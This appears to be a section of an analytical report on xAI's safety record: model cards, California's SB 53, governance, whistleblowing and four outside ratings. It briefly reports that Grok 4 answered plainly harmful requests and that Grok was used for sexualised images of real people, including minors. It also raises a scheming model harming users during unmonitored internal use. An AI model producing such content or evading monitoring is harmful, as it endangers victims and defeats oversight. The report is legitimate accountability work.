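Grok 4.8 is too recent to judge. According to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026), Musk said on 10 November that the model had entered reinforcement learning and would then have a limited rollout. At the end of the month, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) described it as reportedly still in beta testing, with no release date.

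xAI now states on its *Trust & Safety* page that it publishes "detailed model cards for each of our frontier models". This is more specific than its promise at Seoul, but it does not commit xAI to publishing a card by the day of release.

### What SB 53 requires

California law now sets the missing deadline for publishing safety documents. An analysis written for the California State Assembly before SB 53 passed called the bill "light-touch" and based on transparency. The bill would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy, and a transparency report for each model they released, but would not prescribe particular safety standards.

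Under the law as passed, a developer must publish the transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. Large developers must also follow their own published frameworks and report serious incidents to the state.

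SB 53 took effect too late to apply to Grok 4's missing card or the Grok Code Fast 1 violation. If xAI released a comparable new model today and published no safety information for six weeks, it would break the law. SB 53 applies to the 2026 models, so the unclear dates matter more than they would have a year earlier. A late card would not by itself prove a violation, because xAI could have published the required information in a separate document by the day of release.

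## Safety research, governance and the findings of other raters

AI Lab Watch gave xAI zero for both safety research and planning, and other evidence supports both marks. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted technical safety publications by nine companies since 2023. It found 46 from Anthropic, 40 from Google DeepMind, 28 from OpenAI, 9 from Meta and 4 from Alibaba Cloud. It found none from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

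The count covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm, such as interpretability (studying what happens inside a model) and research on dangerous capability evaluations. It excludes model cards, so the tests xAI reports for its Grok models do not count. Counting papers ignores their quality and favours companies with large research staffs, but adjusting for either would not raise xAI's result above zero.

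A company can also support safety research by letting outsiders study its models closely. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed only one example of such access for xAI, the published weights of Grok-1. Researchers can use the weights to run the model on their own machines, look inside it and retrain it. But Grok-1 dates from 2023, so studying it reveals little about what Grok 4 can do. The institute found no mentoring or research funding from xAI in 2025 or 2026. By comparison, OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research.

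Open weights probably also explain why AI Lab Watch gave DeepSeek 8% for safety research when DeepSeek had published no safety papers. DeepSeek releases the weights of its best models. This has drawbacks as well as benefits, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised DeepSeek and Meta for it because anybody who has the weights can train the safeguards away.

### No plan for more powerful AI

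In its survey for the December 2025 Index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had a plan to keep artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) controllable, safe and beneficial. xAI answered "No" rather than "No, but we're working on it", the option Z.ai chose.

This fits xAI's zero for planning on AI Lab Watch, a score that OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek also received. In 2026 the institute found no explicit strategy for controlling such systems even at the three leading companies.

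xAI has no public plan for monitoring the models it uses internally, where a scheming model could do damage before any customer saw it. It told the institute that it had safeguards against misuse for internal users and that it restricted staff access to versions of its models without refusal training. It did not tick the option of logging all internal use and keeping the records for at least 30 days, as Z.ai did.

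### A benefit corporation until May 2024

xAI began in March 2023 as an ordinary Nevada company. A month later it became a benefit corporation, with the stated purpose of having a positive effect on society and the environment. It dropped that status in May 2024 without announcing the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI nevertheless continued to call itself a "Nevada benefit corporation" in court, first when it sued OpenAI in November 2024 and most recently in May 2025.

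Benefit status can give directors legal room to put safety ahead of profit, though it does not make them do so. Meta and Google are ordinary for-profit companies too, so xAI's present form is not unusual. Anthropic has both benefit status and an independent trust that gains the power to choose most of its board. The inaccurate description is the more worrying part of xAI's history, because it could lead outsiders to think the company still had a safeguard it had given up.

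SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 at a valuation of roughly $250 billion. The Future of Life Institute, which gathered evidence until 3 June, recorded the sale but did not record any new safety duty or oversight body that came with it.

### Who is responsible for safety?

The institute's reviewers wrote in 2026 that xAI's safety framework "lacks a defined decision-making authority" and has no advisory, audit or oversight body. They reasoned that the limits are "effectively non-binding" if nobody is responsible for acting when a model exceeds them. But their evidence sheets cite the August 2025 framework, which xAI had replaced in December. The reviewers also saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. In the 2025 survey, xAI had left a question about its technical safety teams blank.

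xAI has a whistleblowing policy but has not published it. Its survey answers, which the Future of Life Institute printed, describe some of the protections. The compliance or legal department oversees the policy, and investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. Employees can report anonymously, and the policy protects those who report in good faith even if they turn out to be wrong.

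But the policy explicitly covers only one of the kinds of concern in the survey, violations of laws and regulations. It does not mention breaches of xAI's own safety framework or pressure to suppress safety concerns. It also does not specify which forms of retaliation it forbids or set deadlines for answering reports. The institute scored the policy at 1.0 out of 10, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

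SB 53 has since narrowed the gap. It requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and monthly updates to the person who made the report. It also requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so breaking a framework can now be a legal violation. xAI's policy, as the company described it in 2025, already covers legal violations. xAI may have rewritten the policy to comply with SB 53, but outsiders cannot check because the company had still not published it by June 2026.

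### Four ratings

Besides AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, two other groups have rated xAI. SaferAI, the nonprofit behind the study of twelve safety frameworks, specialises in risk management. Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their models.

| Rating | Who judges | Material | Result for xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Lab Watch | One researcher | Public documents | 3% (July 2025), 4% (September 2025) |
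| Future of Life Institute | A panel of outside experts | Public documents, safety benchmarks and a company survey | D- (December 2024), D (July and December 2025), F (July 2026) |
| SaferAI | Risk management specialists | Published safety policies | 0 out of 5 (October 2024), 18% (July 2025) |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Stanford researchers | Company disclosures | 14 out of 100 (December 2025) |

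The raters use different scales, so SaferAI's 18% is not a better result than AI Lab Watch's 4%. SaferAI's zero dates from before xAI had published any framework, and in July 2025 the company still had only its draft. The Stanford score measures openness rather than safety, so a company could disclose everything about a dangerous model and still score well.

### Above Meta or below it?

All four raters scored xAI low, but two disagreed about its rank. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute placed xAI fourth of seven companies with a score of 1.23 out of 4.3, ahead of Meta with 1.06. AI Lab Watch ranked Meta ahead of xAI.

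The institute averages six domains with equal weight, and its scores for the two companies show where the difference arose:

| Domain | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 0 | 1.0 |
| Current harms | 1.5 | 1.65 |
| Safety frameworks | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Existential safety | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Governance and accountability | 1.85 | 0.85 |
| Information sharing | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| **Average** | **1.23** | **1.06** |

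xAI was ahead only in the last two domains. If the institute had left them out, Meta would have led by 1.12 to 0.81. AI Lab Watch had no governance category by then and gave information sharing just 8% of the weight, while the two domains together make up a third of the institute's grade. On testing and on preparation for extreme risks, which AI Lab Watch cares about most, both raters put Meta slightly ahead.

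xAI earned its lead in information sharing partly by publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions that steer a deployed model, and partly by answering the institute's survey. Meta did neither, and it lost marks because its leaders played down extreme risks. In governance, the reviewers credited Musk's support for SB 1047 and marked Meta down for lobbying against safety laws and for past retaliation against employees.

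They also described xAI as a public benefit corporation, more than a year after it had ceased to be one. This mistake probably did not affect the ranking. After learning of the change, the institute gave xAI a D for governance in its next edition, which is worth 1.0. With that score in July, xAI would still have finished ahead of Meta, by only about 0.03.

In December 2025 xAI came fourth again, with a score of 1.17, but the companies in fourth to eighth place were within 0.19 points of each other. xAI's letter grade was better than Meta's only in information sharing. The order of companies in the lower half of the table therefore means little, much as on AI Lab Watch.

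### From a D to an F

By July 2026 xAI's score had fallen to 0.65, seventh of nine, while Meta had risen to fourth with 1.32. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F for current harms, and reviewers cited reports that people had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including minors. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's risk assessment, which had no data on whether its models could speed up AI research.

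Changes in the grading may explain some of the fall in xAI's score. DeepSeek's score dropped by 0.55, slightly more than xAI's 0.52, and the governance grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai all fell from D to F. The panel had changed a little, and the institute had added indicators for safety incidents and military use.

xAI also did not answer the survey, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is itself one of the institute's indicators, and it gives the reviewers information they cannot find elsewhere. Meta shows how much this can matter. It completed the 2026 survey, having skipped the previous one, and its whistleblowing score rose from 2.2 to 4.7 as the institute learned more about its policies. xAI's stayed at 1.0 because the institute reused its earlier answers.

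### Why agreement between raters is weak evidence

The four low ratings are not fully independent, because the raters share sources and sometimes use each other's work. SaferAI did the analysis behind the institute's framework grades in July 2025, and the institute's panel then applied its own weights. SaferAI's 18% and the institute's D+ for xAI's framework that month are therefore largely based on the same analysis. In 2026 SaferAI still supplied indicators and evidence, but the panel did all the scoring.

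The institute used Stein-Perlman's research tracker, but this matters less for xAI because the institute also searched for that company's papers itself. Although both searches used the same definition of safety research, neither found any by xAI, and that is better evidence than two ratings of the same framework would be.

All four raters depend largely on what xAI chose to publish. If the company described a safeguard that did not work, they might all give xAI credit for it, and a fifth rater using the same documents would not help much.

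Mistakes can spread in the same way. In its July 2025 edition, the institute said xAI's legal purpose was to advance scientific discovery and understand the universe. It later found that the phrase came from a third-party article written by Grok, and corrected the error.

The ratings are still strong evidence about what xAI disclosed, but they are much weaker evidence about what it did.

### Testing the product directly

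The institute's current harms domain is a partial exception, because it uses results from tests of the models themselves. In 2025 and 2026, some of these results came from the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. xAI received a D+ in this domain in July 2025 and an F in both later editions, so his role as the company's adviser does not seem to have helped its grade.

Ordinary users can also test a model without relying on xAI's documents. In July 2025 an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 answered plainly harmful requests without any special technique. The user's anonymity matters less than it would for a claim about events inside the company, because anyone with access to the model could repeat the requests until xAI changed it. AI Lab Watch's conclusion that Grok 4 had no meaningful safeguards at its release supports the report.

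Such a test shows that the product's safeguards failed on those requests at that time. It does not show how often they failed, or whether the answers were accurate enough to help somebody cause harm, which would take an expert to judge. It also cannot show what xAI had tested before the release, because a user would have received the same answers whether the company ran no tests, ran poor ones that missed the problem, or found the problem and released the model anyway.

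xAI's own account settles little. In the 2025 survey it told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned independent organisations to test Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities before the release, and that they could publish their findings after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted them. The form asked for the names of the testers and the risks they had covered, but xAI gave neither. The institute recommended that xAI allow more testing before future releases than it had for Grok 4.
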